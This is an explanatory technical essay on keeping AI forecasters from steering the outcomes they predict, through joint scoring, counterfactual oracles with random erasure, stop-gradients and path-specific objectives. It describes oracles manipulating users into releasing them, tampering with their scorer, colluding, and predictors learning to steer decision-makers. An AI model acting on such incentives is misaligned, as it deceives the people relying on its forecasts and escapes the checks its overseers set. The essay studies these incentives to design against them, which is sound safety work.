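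Predictors trained without a joint score became the most accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Hudson compared them with two versions of joint scoring. One set the predictor against an identical copy of itself. The other used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to produce two slightly different forecasts from one model. With both, accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

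A second experiment started with predictors that had already learned to steer the decision-maker. Competing against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the prediction's effect on the decision-maker's choice from the training signal. The dropout version reduced steering faster and further than removing that effect. Hudson suggests that small disagreements help because the more accurate forecaster gains when the decision-maker takes the action the forecasters disagree about.

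### Unequal knowledge and collusion

The cancellation is exact only when the forecasters report the same probability. Under the joint Brier score, a forecaster's stake in default is twice the difference between its report and its rival's, so the forecaster with the lower report gains from survival.

Suppose the rival learned from unread forecasts and always reports 0.3. The lender again publishes the average. An accurate forecaster would report 0.2, since the average would be 0.25 and the firm would default with probability 0.2. Under the joint score, the best report is 1/6, which makes the true probability 0.193. The forecaster understates the risk by nearly 3 points because calming creditors improves its score. If it were scored only on its own Brier score, it would report 0.1, so even a poorly informed rival reduces the steering.

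In other cases a poor rival gives no protection. Suppose one of the government's two predictors has no information and reports 0.5 for both options, which always earns a Brier score of −0.25. The other predictor's joint score is then its own score plus 0.25, so it has the same incentives as if it were alone. If the government averages the forecasts, honest reporting leads it to give aid, and the joint score is 0.01. If the predictor instead reports 0.99 with aid, aid looks slightly worse than no aid, so the government withholds it and the joint score rises to 0.20.

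Hudson is less concerned about unequal information when both forecasts come from the same model, and the dropout results offer some support for this view. But dropout makes the forecasts disagree at random, so neither is consistently better informed than the other. The experiments therefore do not test a predictor that can identify the options on which it is better informed and steer the decision-maker towards them.

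Two predictors cannot collude to raise both their scores, because the scores always sum to zero. They could still collude for another reason, such as wanting the government to withhold aid. If both reported 0.99, neither would score worse than if both were honest. But each would have to trust the other not to switch to the honest report, which would gain the one who switched 0.35.

When the decision-maker averages many forecasts, one honest predictor may be unable to change the decision, but several acting together can change it and profit at the expense of dishonest ones. In the preprint of the same paper, Hudson (2024) proves that averaging works with any number of predictors if groups can coordinate this way.

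Identical copies of one model could make the joint score ineffective without communicating. If a copy predicts that the other will make the same report, its expected joint score is 0 whatever it reports, so it has no incentive to report honestly. Hudson's training procedure avoids this by holding the other copy's forecast fixed when updating the model.

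## Counterfactual oracles: scoring only the reports nobody read

A lender can remove the reward for steering and keep the ordinary Brier score by hiding a few forecasts at random, publishing the rest, and scoring only the hidden ones. Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed this design in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) and called it the counterfactual oracle.

Counterfactual oracles are meant to guard against more than self-fulfilling forecasts. The proposal assumes an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that can only answer questions. It also assumes that at least one possible answer would lead users to release the oracle, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. If the oracle is still running when people read its answers, it will give the answer that gets it released. Switching it off before anyone reads the answer removes that incentive, but also leaves it with no incentive to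 be accurate. The design therefore has to reward the oracle for accuracy when nobody reads its answer.

### One round of the design

For the firm that may default, a round goes like this:

1. The lender asks for the probability that the firm will default within the year.
2. The oracle reports p.
3. A random draw decides whether to hide the report. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. Suppose its probability is 5%.
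4. If there is no erasure, the lender gives the oracle a score of 0 and switches it off. Only then does anyone read the report, and the lender publishes it.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever sees the report. An automatic system stores it, waits to see whether the firm defaults, and scores the report against what happened.

Let E be the erasure, ε its probability, and S(y, p) a proper score. The published reports contribute nothing, so the expected score is

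ε × E[S(y, p) | E]

Creditors do not see an erased report, so the probability of default given E is the same whatever the oracle reported. In the example it is 0.3, the rate without a forecast. Under the Brier score, the expected score is therefore

−ε × [(p − 0.3)² + 0.21]

The expected score no longer depends on the reaction curve f, and ε only changes its scale. The best report is 0.3, with an expected score of −0.0105 when ε is 5%. The self-consistent report of 1/6 would get −0.0114, and a report of 0, which was best when the lender scored published forecasts, would get −0.015.

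Erasure also makes the choice among proper scores matter less. Armstrong and O'Rourke build their scores from a strictly convex function g, as g(p) + (y − p)g′(p). With g(p) = p², this gives 2yp − p², which is the Brier score plus y². If the lender scored published forecasts, the Brier score would lead to a report of 0 and the other score to 0.5, even though the two are usually treated as equivalent. With erasure, both lead to 0.3, because the report can no longer affect y.

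Once creditors read the report of 0.3, 22% of firms default. The published figure is 8 percentage points too high, hardly better than the 10-point error of the forecaster that reported 0. The design does change how the oracle chooses its report. For the weaker firm, with f(p) = 0.5 + 0.4p, a forecaster scored on published reports predicted certain default, and 90% of firms defaulted. If 60% of such firms default without a forecast, the counterfactual oracle reports 0.6 and 74% default. The forecast still does harm, but the oracle gains nothing from it and does not push the rate to an extreme.

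The score for published reports can be any constant, as long as the report cannot influence the draw. With a constant of 0, the oracle scores higher when the lender publishes, since an erased report scores −0.21 on average. An oracle that could influence the draw would use its report to avoid erasure.

### Two diagrams of the same design

In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt and colleagues use a biased coin for the draw and a separate diagram for each result. Heads puts the system in "read mode" and tails in "reward mode".

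| Arrow | Read mode | Reward mode |
|---|---|---|
| Report → default | present | absent |
| Default → score | absent | present |
| Report → score | absent | present |

In read mode the report can change the default rate, but the score is always 0. The default rate affects the score only in reward mode, where the report cannot change it. Everitt and colleagues use their older definition of an incentive, based on the value of control, so they say that an incentive to influence the world remains in reward mode. They argue that the system never has this incentive and the ability to act on it at the same time. By the narrower path test, neither diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on default.

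The result changes if we put both modes in one diagram, with the coin as a chance node. The coin needs an arrow to default, because it determines whether creditors see the report, and another to the score, because it determines whether the outcome counts. The diagram also needs the arrows from report to default and from default to score, since each matters for one result of the coin. These two arrows form a path from report through default to score, so the diagram admits the incentive.

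The incentive is nevertheless absent. If the coin lands heads, the score is 0 whether or not the firm defaults. If it lands tails, the report has no effect on whether the firm defaults. Replacing the actual outcome with the one that a different report would have caused therefore never changes the score. An arrow shows only that one variable affects another in some circumstances, so the graph cannot show that the report's effect on the outcome and the outcome's effect on the score never occur together. The joint Brier score also had a path without an incentive, but only because the two forecasters made equal reports, whereas here the incentive is absent for every reaction curve and every score.

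Everitt and colleagues instead draw a twin network in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*. It contains two copies of the world with the same background conditions. In the actual copy, an arrow runs from the report to default. In the counterfactual copy, nobody reads the report, so that arrow is missing. Only the counterfactual outcome affects the score, so no path runs from the report through either outcome to the score.

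Because the two copies share the same background, they describe the same firm with the same luck. Each firm again has a random number from 1 to 100. Firms numbered up to 30 default if nobody reads a forecast, and those numbered up to 22 default after a published forecast of 0.3. A firm numbered 25 therefore survives in the actual copy but defaults in the counterfactual one, and the oracle is scored as if it had defaulted.

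No lender could compute that score, because nobody can observe what firm 25 would have done without the forecast. But since the coin chooses at random which forecasts to erase, the firms whose forecasts are erased resemble the others on average, and their default rate estimates the rate in the counterfactual copy. The two-mode design is therefore a practical way to train for the objective that the twin network describes.

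### Hiding the coin from the oracle

The oracle must not know the mode when it reports. If it knew that the lender would publish, every report would score 0, so it would have no reason to prefer 0.3 to 0 or 1. Only its erased reports, which nobody uses, would have to be accurate. The published reports could be anything, so the default rate could end up anywhere between 10% and 50%.

Paul Christiano made the same point about training in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. He proposed choosing which cases to label only after the system has acted on them. If the system cannot predict the choice, it cannot distinguish the cases that train it from the cases where people rely on it, so a system that behaves well in training should also behave well when people rely on it. Christiano would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random number generator for this,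 but he wanted a version that would hold up in extreme cases.

This means the lender can't exempt its largest borrowers from erasure, even though mistakes about them are expensive. The oracle can see a firm's size in its accounts, so it could tell which reports would never be scored. The lender could instead erase 10% of forecasts for small firms and 0.1% for large ones. The best report for each firm would stay the same, because ε only scales the expected score, but the oracle would learn about large firms very slowly.

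Erasure must also be unrelated to whatever causes defaults. The oracle reports the probability of default *given* an erasure, so its report reflects anything that an erasure indicates. Suppose the lender counts a report as erased whenever its publishing system breaks down, which happens mostly in market panics, when 60% of these firms default. An oracle that cannot predict panics would then report close to 0.6 every year.

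### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, company number i made a profit of 26 − i, so profits ranged from 25 down to 0. If people did see it, the profit was 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a published prediction of 6.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Its only input was which company the question concerned, and it learned only from erased rounds. As the number of erased rounds grew, its average squared error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones, because it had learned what profits would be if nobody read the prediction.

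The profit rule determines the expected size of the remaining error. If people read a perfect prediction of the unread profit, the actual profit will be 30% higher than predicted. If every company comes up equally often, the average squared error is about 19, which means a typical error of 4.4 on profits that average 12.5. A self-consistent prediction would be 75% higher than the unread profit, or 10.5 for the company whose unread profit is 6.

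The experiment confirms the derivation, but it hardly tests the safety claim. The network received no feedback from published predictions, so it would have learned the same thing under any reaction rule. It was also far too simple to manipulate anyone.

### Erasure as a way of choosing training data

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) described the design in ordinary machine-learning terms. The oracle is a supervised learner whose labels come from a process that its output cannot affect. The people or systems producing a label may see the question but not the oracle's answer. The oracle keeps learning after deployment, using cases chosen at random. On this reading, an erasure means that the current case has become a training case.

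The lender that trained a predictor on unread forecasts and then published its reports had independent labels, but no way to keep them up to date, for example after a recession. Refitting to recent defaults would not work, because creditors have seen all the recent forecasts and the report would drift towards a self-consistent one. If the lender hides 5% of its forecasts, it still has new unread cases to learn from.

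In the online discussion *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, one participant worried that scoring every published report 0 could mislead a system that learns from its past rewards. For example, its history might contain a published report of 0.5, which scored 0, and an erased report of 0.3 on a firm that survived, which scored −0.09. A naive learner would treat 0.5 as the better report. Wei Dai's version skips the learning step for published cases, which removes the misleading records without changing the intended objective.

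The safety of either version depends on the automatic scorer. Wei Dai originally wrote that self-confirming predictions could not happen if only a simple, secure program read the output. Alex Turner replied that the loss comes from a physical system, which the oracle might be able to affect. That would add an arrow that the designers had left out of the reward-mode diagram. Christiano answered that gradient descent would not optimise for such tampering. The exchange led Wei Dai to revise his view, because a network might learn to reduce its loss by any available means, including changing the label. In training, it would look the same as a network that only predicts until it had an opportunity to tamper.

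### Erasures that happen only in a model

Erasing real answers deprives people of forecasts, so Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, moved the erasures into the oracle's model of the world, which lets people read every answer. His design uses two models. A learning model represents how the real world responds to what the oracle displays. A planning model is a copy in which the people always see a blank screen. The oracle computes which answer would most accurately predict events in the planning model, then displays that answer in the real world.

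The oracle has to learn what happens when no forecast is shown, which is difficult if its records only cover cases where one was. In the default example, a lender that has always published its forecasts could learn the whole reaction curve and still not know that the default rate without a forecast is 30%. If the model treated the absence of a forecast as a report of 0, the oracle would report 0.1, and 14% of firms would default.

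Holtman recognises this problem and describes real erasures as a kind of exploration, meaning actions a system takes to gather data. He also suggests using records from times when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which gave them no more relevant information than a blank screen would. This could work if firms often go without a forecast, but if the lender normally publishes one for every firm, creditors may take a missing forecast as bad news.

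A similar idea appears in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without acting. Users could ask it how likely an event is on the assumption that its answer will be deleted immediately. The paper warns that if this assumption contradicts the training data, the probability is undefined and any answer could appear valid. Occasionally erasing real answers would prevent the contradiction, but it has the drawback that Holtman wanted to avoid.

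### Answers about a world in which nobody read them

Heitzig objects that the question has a false premise. It assumes that nobody reads the answer, so anyone who does read it knows that the forecast describes the wrong world. Armstrong accepted much of this in 2019, when he offered a prize for good questions to ask such oracles. His announcement, *Contest*, says that a counterfactual oracle's answer might not mean anything real to us, because it is about a world we don't live in.

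A participant in *Problems with counterfactual oracles* hoped that accidental effects would be minor if the oracle was not looking for self-confirming predictions. This is reasonable for questions that few people react to, but the design doesn't guarantee it. The error is the gap between the outcome when no forecast is published and the outcome after the oracle's forecast is published. This gap can be large even when creditors respond only weakly to changes in the forecast figure. If they panic when no forecast is published but are calm after any forecast, the oracle will report a high risk that disappears once the report is published.

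A better reply is that people sometimes want to know what would happen if nobody read the report. Holtman points out that a forecast of future risks *should* defeat itself, because a warning is meant to make people prevent what it predicts. The forecast "Thirty per cent of these firms will fail if we say nothing" helps a lender decide whether to intervene, and it remains true after the lender has read it. The figure misleads creditors who take it as a firm's actual chance of default.

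Armstrong's contest also produced questions for which the premise does little harm. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* reports that the best suggestions asked the oracle what people would have achieved by doing some difficult work themselves. Wei Dai, for instance, proposed asking it to predict the best posts that would appear on a research forum if nobody saw its answer. Any good arguments in those posts would still be good if someone read them early.

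Heitzig's objection therefore seems right about forecasts that people will act on as forecasts, but much weaker for baselines and for work done in advance. He prefers to ask what will happen once people have read the answer, and proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* instead keeps the counterfactual question and adds a second copy of the system to judge whether revealing the first answer would do harm, without changing that answer. In the firm's case, the lender could use the second copy to learn privately that publishing 0.3 would lead to a default rate of 22%.

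### What erased forecasts cost

Each erasure leaves someone without a forecast. Suppose the lender has 1,000 firms like the one in the example and hides 5% of its forecasts. About 15 of the 50 affected firms will default, compared with 11 if it had published 0.3 for them as well, so collecting a year's training data leads to about four extra defaults.

The oracle also learns little from fifty cases. A default rate estimated from them has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. Reducing this to 1 point would take about 2,100 erased firms, or 42 years of data, and cause 168 extra defaults. The lender can erase fewer firms by first training the oracle on records from before it published forecasts, and using erasures only to detect changes. Wei Dai suggested this combination in the discussion of the design's problems.

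Some questions require people to act when the answer is erased. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is informative only if someone tests the treatment when the answer is erased. Otherwise the automatic system has no result to score the answer against. Armstrong's contest announcement gives a similar example, in which a funder is choosing a research team. The funder commits in advance that, if it does not see the answer, it will fund two randomly chosen teams for a year and compare their results. It can then ask the oracle which team would most consistently do better.

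Such commitments are hardest to keep when the stakes are high. A health agency that had erased an epidemic forecast would be under great pressure to recover it. If officials would read the hidden report in an emergency, the path from report to outcome to score is open again in the cases that matter most.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design doesn't use erasure. A "low-bandwidth" oracle chooses from a short list of answers that its designers believe are safe, and people always read its choice. If the list for the firm were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, an oracle with the Brier score would report 0.1 and 14% of firms would default. The oracle's report still influences the outcome, but the list limits how much. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend using this design for questions whose best answer is the same whether or not people hear it. The firm's default is not such a question, because the best answer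 on the list is 0.1 if people hear it and 0.3 if nobody does.

### Other oracles and later questions

The derivation assumes that nobody reads any forecast of the outcome after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn against asking a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is erased. The first oracle might predict this, and its report would then describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

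The same thing can happen without anyone intending it. A commenter on Wei Dai's post imagined several groups each building a counterfactual oracle without coordinating their erasures. When one group hides its prediction, the others' predictions are still public, so the oracles learn from one another's effects. The commenter feared that they would eventually make manipulative predictions.

A simple case suggests a milder result. Suppose two lenders each hide 5% of their forecasts, independently, and creditors react to whatever forecast they can see. When one lender's forecast is hidden, the other's is public 95% of the time. If both oracles settle on the same report p, it must satisfy

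p = 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.4p) + 0.05 × 0.3

which gives p = 0.177. Neither oracle is steering, because each treats the other's report as given. But they no longer report the unread rate of 0.3, and they have moved almost all the way to the self-consistent 1/6. The lenders could restore the original design by sharing one random draw, so that both forecasts are hidden together. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) recommends a stricter condition for AI systems that predict the world by simulating it, which is to have them imagine a world with no other predictive models, or one where everybody ignores them.

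Later questions can create a real incentive to steer. Suppose the lender will ask about a second firm with the same creditors next year, and the oracle's objective is the sum of both scores. Suppose also that publishing a report of 0 for the first firm would calm creditors enough to lower the second firm's default rate from 30% to 10% when no forecast is published for that firm. Reporting 0 instead of 0.3 lowers the expected score on the first question by 0.0045 but raises it on the second by 0.0057, because the first report will probably be published and the second may then be erased. Neither draw blocks the causal path from the first report through the creditors to the second score.

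For this reason, Armstrong's announcement requires each oracle to be episodic. It answers once, receives its score by the end of the episode, faces no further questions before then, and has an objective that covers only that episode. If the lender follows this rule, the gain of 0.0057 doesn't count and 0.3 is again the best report. The limit has to be part of the oracle's objective, because an oracle that is only switched off after each answer could still favour reports that help its successors.

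Even episodic oracles can be linked by what they predict. One contestant suggested promising to write a useful message to one's past self a week after any erasure, and asking the oracle to predict that message. The message could itself contain another oracle's prediction of a still later message, and so on. The contestant warned that if a hostile AI eventually arose in the world where the oracle's answer was erased, it could write the last message, which the chain of predictions would then carry back to the present. To break the chain, the contestant later proposed that after an erasure, users of an oracle that predicts N days ahead stop consulting oracles for N days, with insurance bought in advance to cover their losses.

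## Stop-gradients: removing the outcome's response from the learning signal

A lender that wants creditors to read every forecast can still remove the reward for steering defaults by changing how the forecaster learns from its scores. A stop-gradient makes training treat a quantity, here the probability of default, as a constant, so that no learning signal passes through it. The lender adjusts its forecasts to fit the defaults that follow, but ignores how each adjustment will change later defaults.

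### Two terms in the gradient

As before, the expected Brier score for the firm with f(p) = 0.1 + 0.4p changes with the report at a rate of

2(f(p) − p) + 0.4(2p − 1)

A stop-gradient keeps the direct term, 2(f(p) − p), which rewards accuracy, and deletes the steering term, 0.4(2p − 1).

Oesterheld and colleagues write the new objective as S(p, ⊥f(p)), where the symbol ⊥ keeps the value of f(p) but sets its rate of change to zero. No mathematical function does both, so ⊥ stands for an operation in machine-learning software, which PyTorch calls "detach".

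The table shows three procedures, each starting from a report of 0.3. The two gradient methods change the report by a quarter of the gradient at each step. Under full retraining, the lender publishes the default rate it has just seen.

| Step | Full gradient | Direct term only | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.220 | 0.260 | 0.220 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.232 | 0.188 |
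| 3 | 0.083 | 0.212 | 0.175 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.199 | 0.170 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.189 | 0.168 |
| Resting point | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

At a report of 0.3, both terms equal −0.16, so both push the report down. Below 1/6 they have opposite signs. For example, at 0.1 the direct term is +0.08 because the forecast is too low, but the steering term is −0.32. Following the full gradient therefore takes the report down to 0, while following the direct term alone would bring it back up to 1/6.

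Full retraining reaches 1/6 sooner because it takes larger steps. With the Brier score, each retraining moves the prediction by half of the direct term. This shrinks the distance to 1/6 to 40% of its previous value, compared with 70% for the smaller steps.

In an Alignment Forum post, Treutlein and Hudson show that for any smooth proper score, the direct term is similarly f(p) − p multiplied by the rate at which the forecaster's stake changes with its report. The score therefore affects how fast the report moves but not where it can settle. The lender doesn't need to know how responsive creditors are, whereas it needed to know this to choose an exponential score.

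The method can also work with three outcomes, where no proper score could guarantee accuracy. In the earlier example, the forecaster reported 63.6% for repayment, 27.3% for restructuring and 9.1% for default. Refitting once to the resulting outcomes gives 63.6%, 18.2% and 18.2%. Refitting again gives 60%, 20% and 20%, which is self-consistent.

### Learning from one outcome at a time

Ordinary training often includes a stop-gradient without anyone adding one. Suppose the lender publishes p for one firm, waits to see whether it defaults, and then adjusts p slightly to improve the score it would have received for that outcome. The gradient for this firm is 2(y − p), where y is 1 if the firm defaulted and 0 if it survived. The calculation treats y as a constant because the outcome has already happened. Averaged over many firms, the gradient is 2(f(p) − p), which is the direct term.

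This lender computes a gradient for each outcome and then averages the gradients. If it averaged the scores first and then measured how the average changes with the report, the result would also include the report's effect on defaults. Suppose it publishes 0.1 for half of its firms and 0.2 for the rest. The default rates would be 14% and 18%, and the average scores −0.122 and −0.148. A method that moves towards the better-scoring report would approach 0.1 and then go below it. The direct term, computed from the same defaults, would raise the report of 0.1 and lower the report of 0.2.

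Oesterheld and colleagues point out that several standard methods average the score first. For instance, policy-gradient methods try actions at random and make the successful ones more likely. A system can also learn a table of the expected score for each report and choose the report with the highest one. Both methods lead to the performative optimum, which is 0 here. Predicting how a forecaster will behave therefore requires knowing which gradient it followed, as well as knowing that it trained on real outcomes with the Brier score.

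Armstrong's "backwards-facing oracle", a related design, trains on the average score its current report would have received on all past outcomes. Treutlein and Hudson prove that if the score and reaction curve are well behaved and the report converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, that value is self-consistent. Old outcomes slow convergence because many of them followed reports the oracle no longer makes.

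If the forecaster calculates f(p) with its own model of the creditors, the training code needs an explicit stop-gradient. Without one, backpropagation could carry the score's gradient through that model and train the forecaster to influence defaults, even before the lender has published anything.

### A game between predictor and outcome

Oesterheld and colleagues also describe the stop-gradient as a game. The predictor chooses the report p and receives the score S(p, q). A second player chooses the probability q and receives S(q, f(p)), so its best choice is always q = f(p). The predictor's best response to q is to report p = q, so the equilibria are exactly the self-consistent reports, where p = q = f(p).

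If the players move at the same time, the steering forecaster's choice of p = 0 is not an equilibrium. The other player chooses 0.1 when p is 0, and the predictor would then rather report 0.1. If both choose 1/6, neither has a reason to change. If the predictor instead moves first and anticipates the response, it can compare the results of different reports and will choose 0 again.

The two players could be parts of one system, with one part forming beliefs and the other reporting them. Treutlein and Hudson suggest that training on historical records might produce such a system. It would learn how the world works and how to match its reports to its beliefs, but it would never gain by changing an outcome, because the records are fixed. When it later made a public forecast, its beliefs would change with the report it was considering, and the only stable combination of belief and report would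 be a self-consistent one.

This prediction differs from the earlier one for a model trained on unread forecasts, which kept reporting 0.3 after publication. That model had learned only a default rate. A system with broad knowledge of creditors might also work out how they would react to its forecast, and report 1/6 without further training. Which happens depends on what the system has learned, which the diagram of its training does not show.

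### When repeated retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues gave the standard condition for retraining to reach a performatively stable model. It uses three quantities:

- The sensitivity ε is the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. They measure the shift by the earth mover's distance, which is the least total distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.
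- The smoothness β limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change.
- The strong convexity γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum.

If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining converges to a unique stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. This is because changing the model by one unit shifts the data by at most ε, which moves the next best-fitting model by at most εβ/γ.

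For the default forecast, changing p by one unit changes the default rate by 0.4, so ε = 0.4. The squared error has β = γ = 2, so εβ/γ = 0.4, the same number that multiplied the gap each round in the retraining column. Perdomo and colleagues' formula guarantees that a lender starting at 0.3 will be within 0.1 percentage points of 1/6 after nine rounds. It actually takes six.

If the lender refits each year to 1,000 new firms, random variation in defaults will keep its report fluctuating around 1/6, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points.

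Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining can fail if any of the three requirements is missing. A small example shows why strong convexity matters. Suppose a parameter θ must lie between −1 and 1, the loss is yθ, and deploying θ makes the outcome y equal to εθ. If θ is positive, so is y, and the loss is then lowest at θ = −1. Deploying −1 makes y negative, so the loss is then lowest at θ = 1. Retraining alternates between these two values forever, for any positive ε, however small. The loss has no curvature in θ, so even a tiny change in the data can move its minimum from one end of the range to the other.

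A sudden jump in the reaction also prevents convergence. Under the government's rescue rule, every firm fails if the lender publishes 0, so the lender publishes 1 the next year. The government then rescues every firm, and the lender goes back to 0.

### Why smaller steps can prevent overshooting

Retraining can also swing back and forth when the reaction is continuous, if the outcome moves strongly against the forecast. Suppose a pessimistic forecast makes the owners put in so much money that f(p) = 0.9 − 1.5p, or 0 where that would be negative. The self-consistent report is 0.36. If a lender starts at 0.3 and publishes each new default rate as its next forecast, each refit overcorrects the last error and creates a larger one in the opposite direction. The forecasts go through 0.45, 0.225, 0.56 and 0.06, until they eventually alternate between 0 and 0.9.

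If the lender instead moves only halfway to each new default rate, its reports go from 0.3 to 0.375, then 0.356 and 0.361, and settle at 0.36. Treutlein and Hudson prove in general that if the slope at a self-consistent report is below 1, sufficiently small steps on the direct term converge to that report from nearby. Full retraining converges only if the slope is between −1 and 1, so it fails on steep downward slopes where small steps still converge.

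When the slope is above 1, raising the report by one percentage point raises the true probability by more than one point, so the direct term pushes the report further away, however small the steps are.

This explains an apparently conflicting result. In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues prove that εβ/γ = 1 is a threshold for gradient descent too. Below it, gradient descent converges with a suitable step size. At or above it, there are cases in which no choice of step sizes works. The threshold describes the worst case for a given ε, which measures how strongly the data react but not in which direction. Slopes of 1.5 and −1.5 have the same ε, but small steps fail for the first and succeed for the second.

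They use travel times to illustrate a reaction that opposes the forecast. If an app predicts a quick trip, more drivers take the route and the trip becomes slower. Suppose a trip takes 30 minutes on a dry day, rain adds 10 minutes, and each minute the forecast rises above 30 deters enough drivers to save half a minute. The stable forecast for a rainy day is then about 36.7 minutes. In this model, once the app publishes that forecast, the trip takes exactly as long as predicted. The error is zero, so the forecast is also the performative optimum and the app would gain nothing by steering the outcome.

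The lender must also decide how often to publish an updated forecast. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare a greedy method, which deploys the model after every example, with a lazy one, which makes many small updates on data from one deployed model before releasing the next. Both converge under the same condition. In their experiments, the greedy method generally did better when the model had little effect on the data, and the lazy one did better when the effect was strong.

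### Retraining neural networks

The convergence results so far require a loss that is strongly convex in the model's parameters. Neural networks don't meet this requirement, since many different settings of their weights can give equally good predictions. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, instead require the loss to be strongly convex in the model's predictions, which is true of most losses. Squared error, for example, is strongly convex in the prediction even when it is not convex in the weights. The paper therefore assumes that the data react to the model's predictions and not to its parameters, which also seems closer to how creditors behave.

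In return, they need a stricter assumption about the reaction. They measure shifts in the data with the χ² divergence, which is finite only if the new distribution produces no cases that were impossible under the old one. They show that if they used the earth mover's distance instead, retraining could oscillate forever.

The corrected theorem guarantees that retraining converges to a unique stable set of predictions if the average of any two available prediction functions is also available and the reaction is weak enough. Networks of a fixed size generally don't meet the averaging condition. For them, the theorem guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of the stable predictions, and the condition on the reaction is twice as strict. The neighbourhood shrinks as the network gets better at approximating the ideal predictions.

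Mofakhami and colleagues tested the theorem on a public credit-scoring dataset, using a small network with six hidden units. In their simulation, applicants with a high predicted risk were more likely to be rejected. These applicants then changed features that are easy to alter, such as their number of open credit lines. Retraining converged at the two reaction strengths for which the theorem guaranteed convergence. The simulated applicants changed their features but never their chance of default, and the researchers had designed the reaction to satisfy their assumptions. The experiment supports the theorem but does not show how real borrowers or creditors would behave.

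A lender can also include older data when it retrains. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Mofakhami, Lacoste-Julien and Gidel, 2024) shows that combining datasets from earlier rounds allows retraining to converge for a broader class of problems, and faster than is possible with standard retraining. For the firm whose owners overreact, if the lender refits each year to the last two years of defaults together, its report swings around 0.36 by smaller and smaller amounts until it settles there.

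### Regret and prediction markets

Oesterheld and colleagues find the same separation of accuracy from steering in two settings that do not need an explicit stop-gradient. One is no-regret learning, which compares a forecaster with a rival who knows the probability of default that the forecaster's report has produced, but not whether the firm will default. Regret is the rival's total score minus the forecaster's.

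The rival always reports f(p), so under the Brier score the expected regret for each firm is (p − f(p))². Over 1,000 firms, a forecaster that always reports 0 has an expected total score of −100 and a regret of 10. One that always reports 1/6 has a worse total score, −139, but no regret. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under some continuity and boundedness conditions, average regret falls to zero if and only if the average gap between p and f(p) falls to zero. The reports need not converge, since they could keep moving between several self-consistent values.

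This result depends on scoring the rival on the outcomes that the forecaster caused. Jagadeesan and colleagues (2022) instead defined regret by scoring the rival on the outcomes its own reports would cause. Under that definition, a forecaster that always reports 1/6 has an expected regret of 0.039 per firm, because a rival could report 0 and calm the creditors. Minimising this regret leads back to the performative optimum, so we can't tell from "no regret" alone whether a method steers.

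The other setting is a prediction market, which combines the forecasts of many traders. In Oesterheld and colleagues' simplified model, each trader submits one probability and is scored with a proper scoring rule. Creditors react to the average of these probabilities, weighted by each trader's share of the capital. A trader with a small share can hardly move that average, so it can gain little except by being accurate.

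With the Brier score, two equal traders would both report 0 for the firm. Ten would report 0.143, and a hundred would report 0.164, close to the self-consistent 1/6. The steering term shrinks in proportion to each trader's weight, even though no trader uses a stop-gradient.

A single large trader can make the market price inaccurate without misleading the others. If one trader holds half of the capital and many tiny ones hold the rest, the large trader reports 0.045 and the small ones 0.136. The market price is 0.091, but 13.6% of such firms default, as the small traders predicted. Oesterheld and colleagues note that readers might then prefer the small traders' forecasts, but if everyone read those instead, creditors would no longer react to the market price as they do in the model.

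### Path-specific objectives

In an influence diagram, a stop-gradient keeps the arrow from report to score and ignores the path from report through default to score. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a way to do this for any decision. A path-specific objective counts only the effects that travel along chosen causal paths. Every variable on the excluded paths takes the value it would have had under a baseline decision.

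The designer defines the objective by choosing a set of arrows to keep, a default decision, and a policy for any later decisions. The objective is the change in utility when the system switches from the default decision to another one and the effect of the switch passes only through the kept arrows.

For a published forecast, let p̄ be the default report. Creditors in the calculation react to p̄, while the scorer receives p. The expected score is

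−(p − f(p̄))² − f(p̄)(1 − f(p̄))

Only the first part depends on p, so the best report is f(p̄). If p̄ is 0.2, for instance, the forecaster reports 0.18.

Farquhar and colleagues apply the idea to tasks with many steps. They call a variable "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by influencing it on purpose, as with a person's political beliefs. Their Proposition 1 concerns a diagram with the arrows into the delicate variables removed, both those from the system's actions and those from the rest of the world's state. This diagram admits no instrumental control incentive on the delicate variables, because no directed path from the decision reaches them. The proposition also shows that, apart from an added constant, the path-specific objective is the ordinary utility with the delicate variables set to the values they would have had under the default action.

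The causal diagram of the real world still has all its arrows. But training has optimised the system for the modified diagram, so the modified diagram is the right one for working out the system's incentives.

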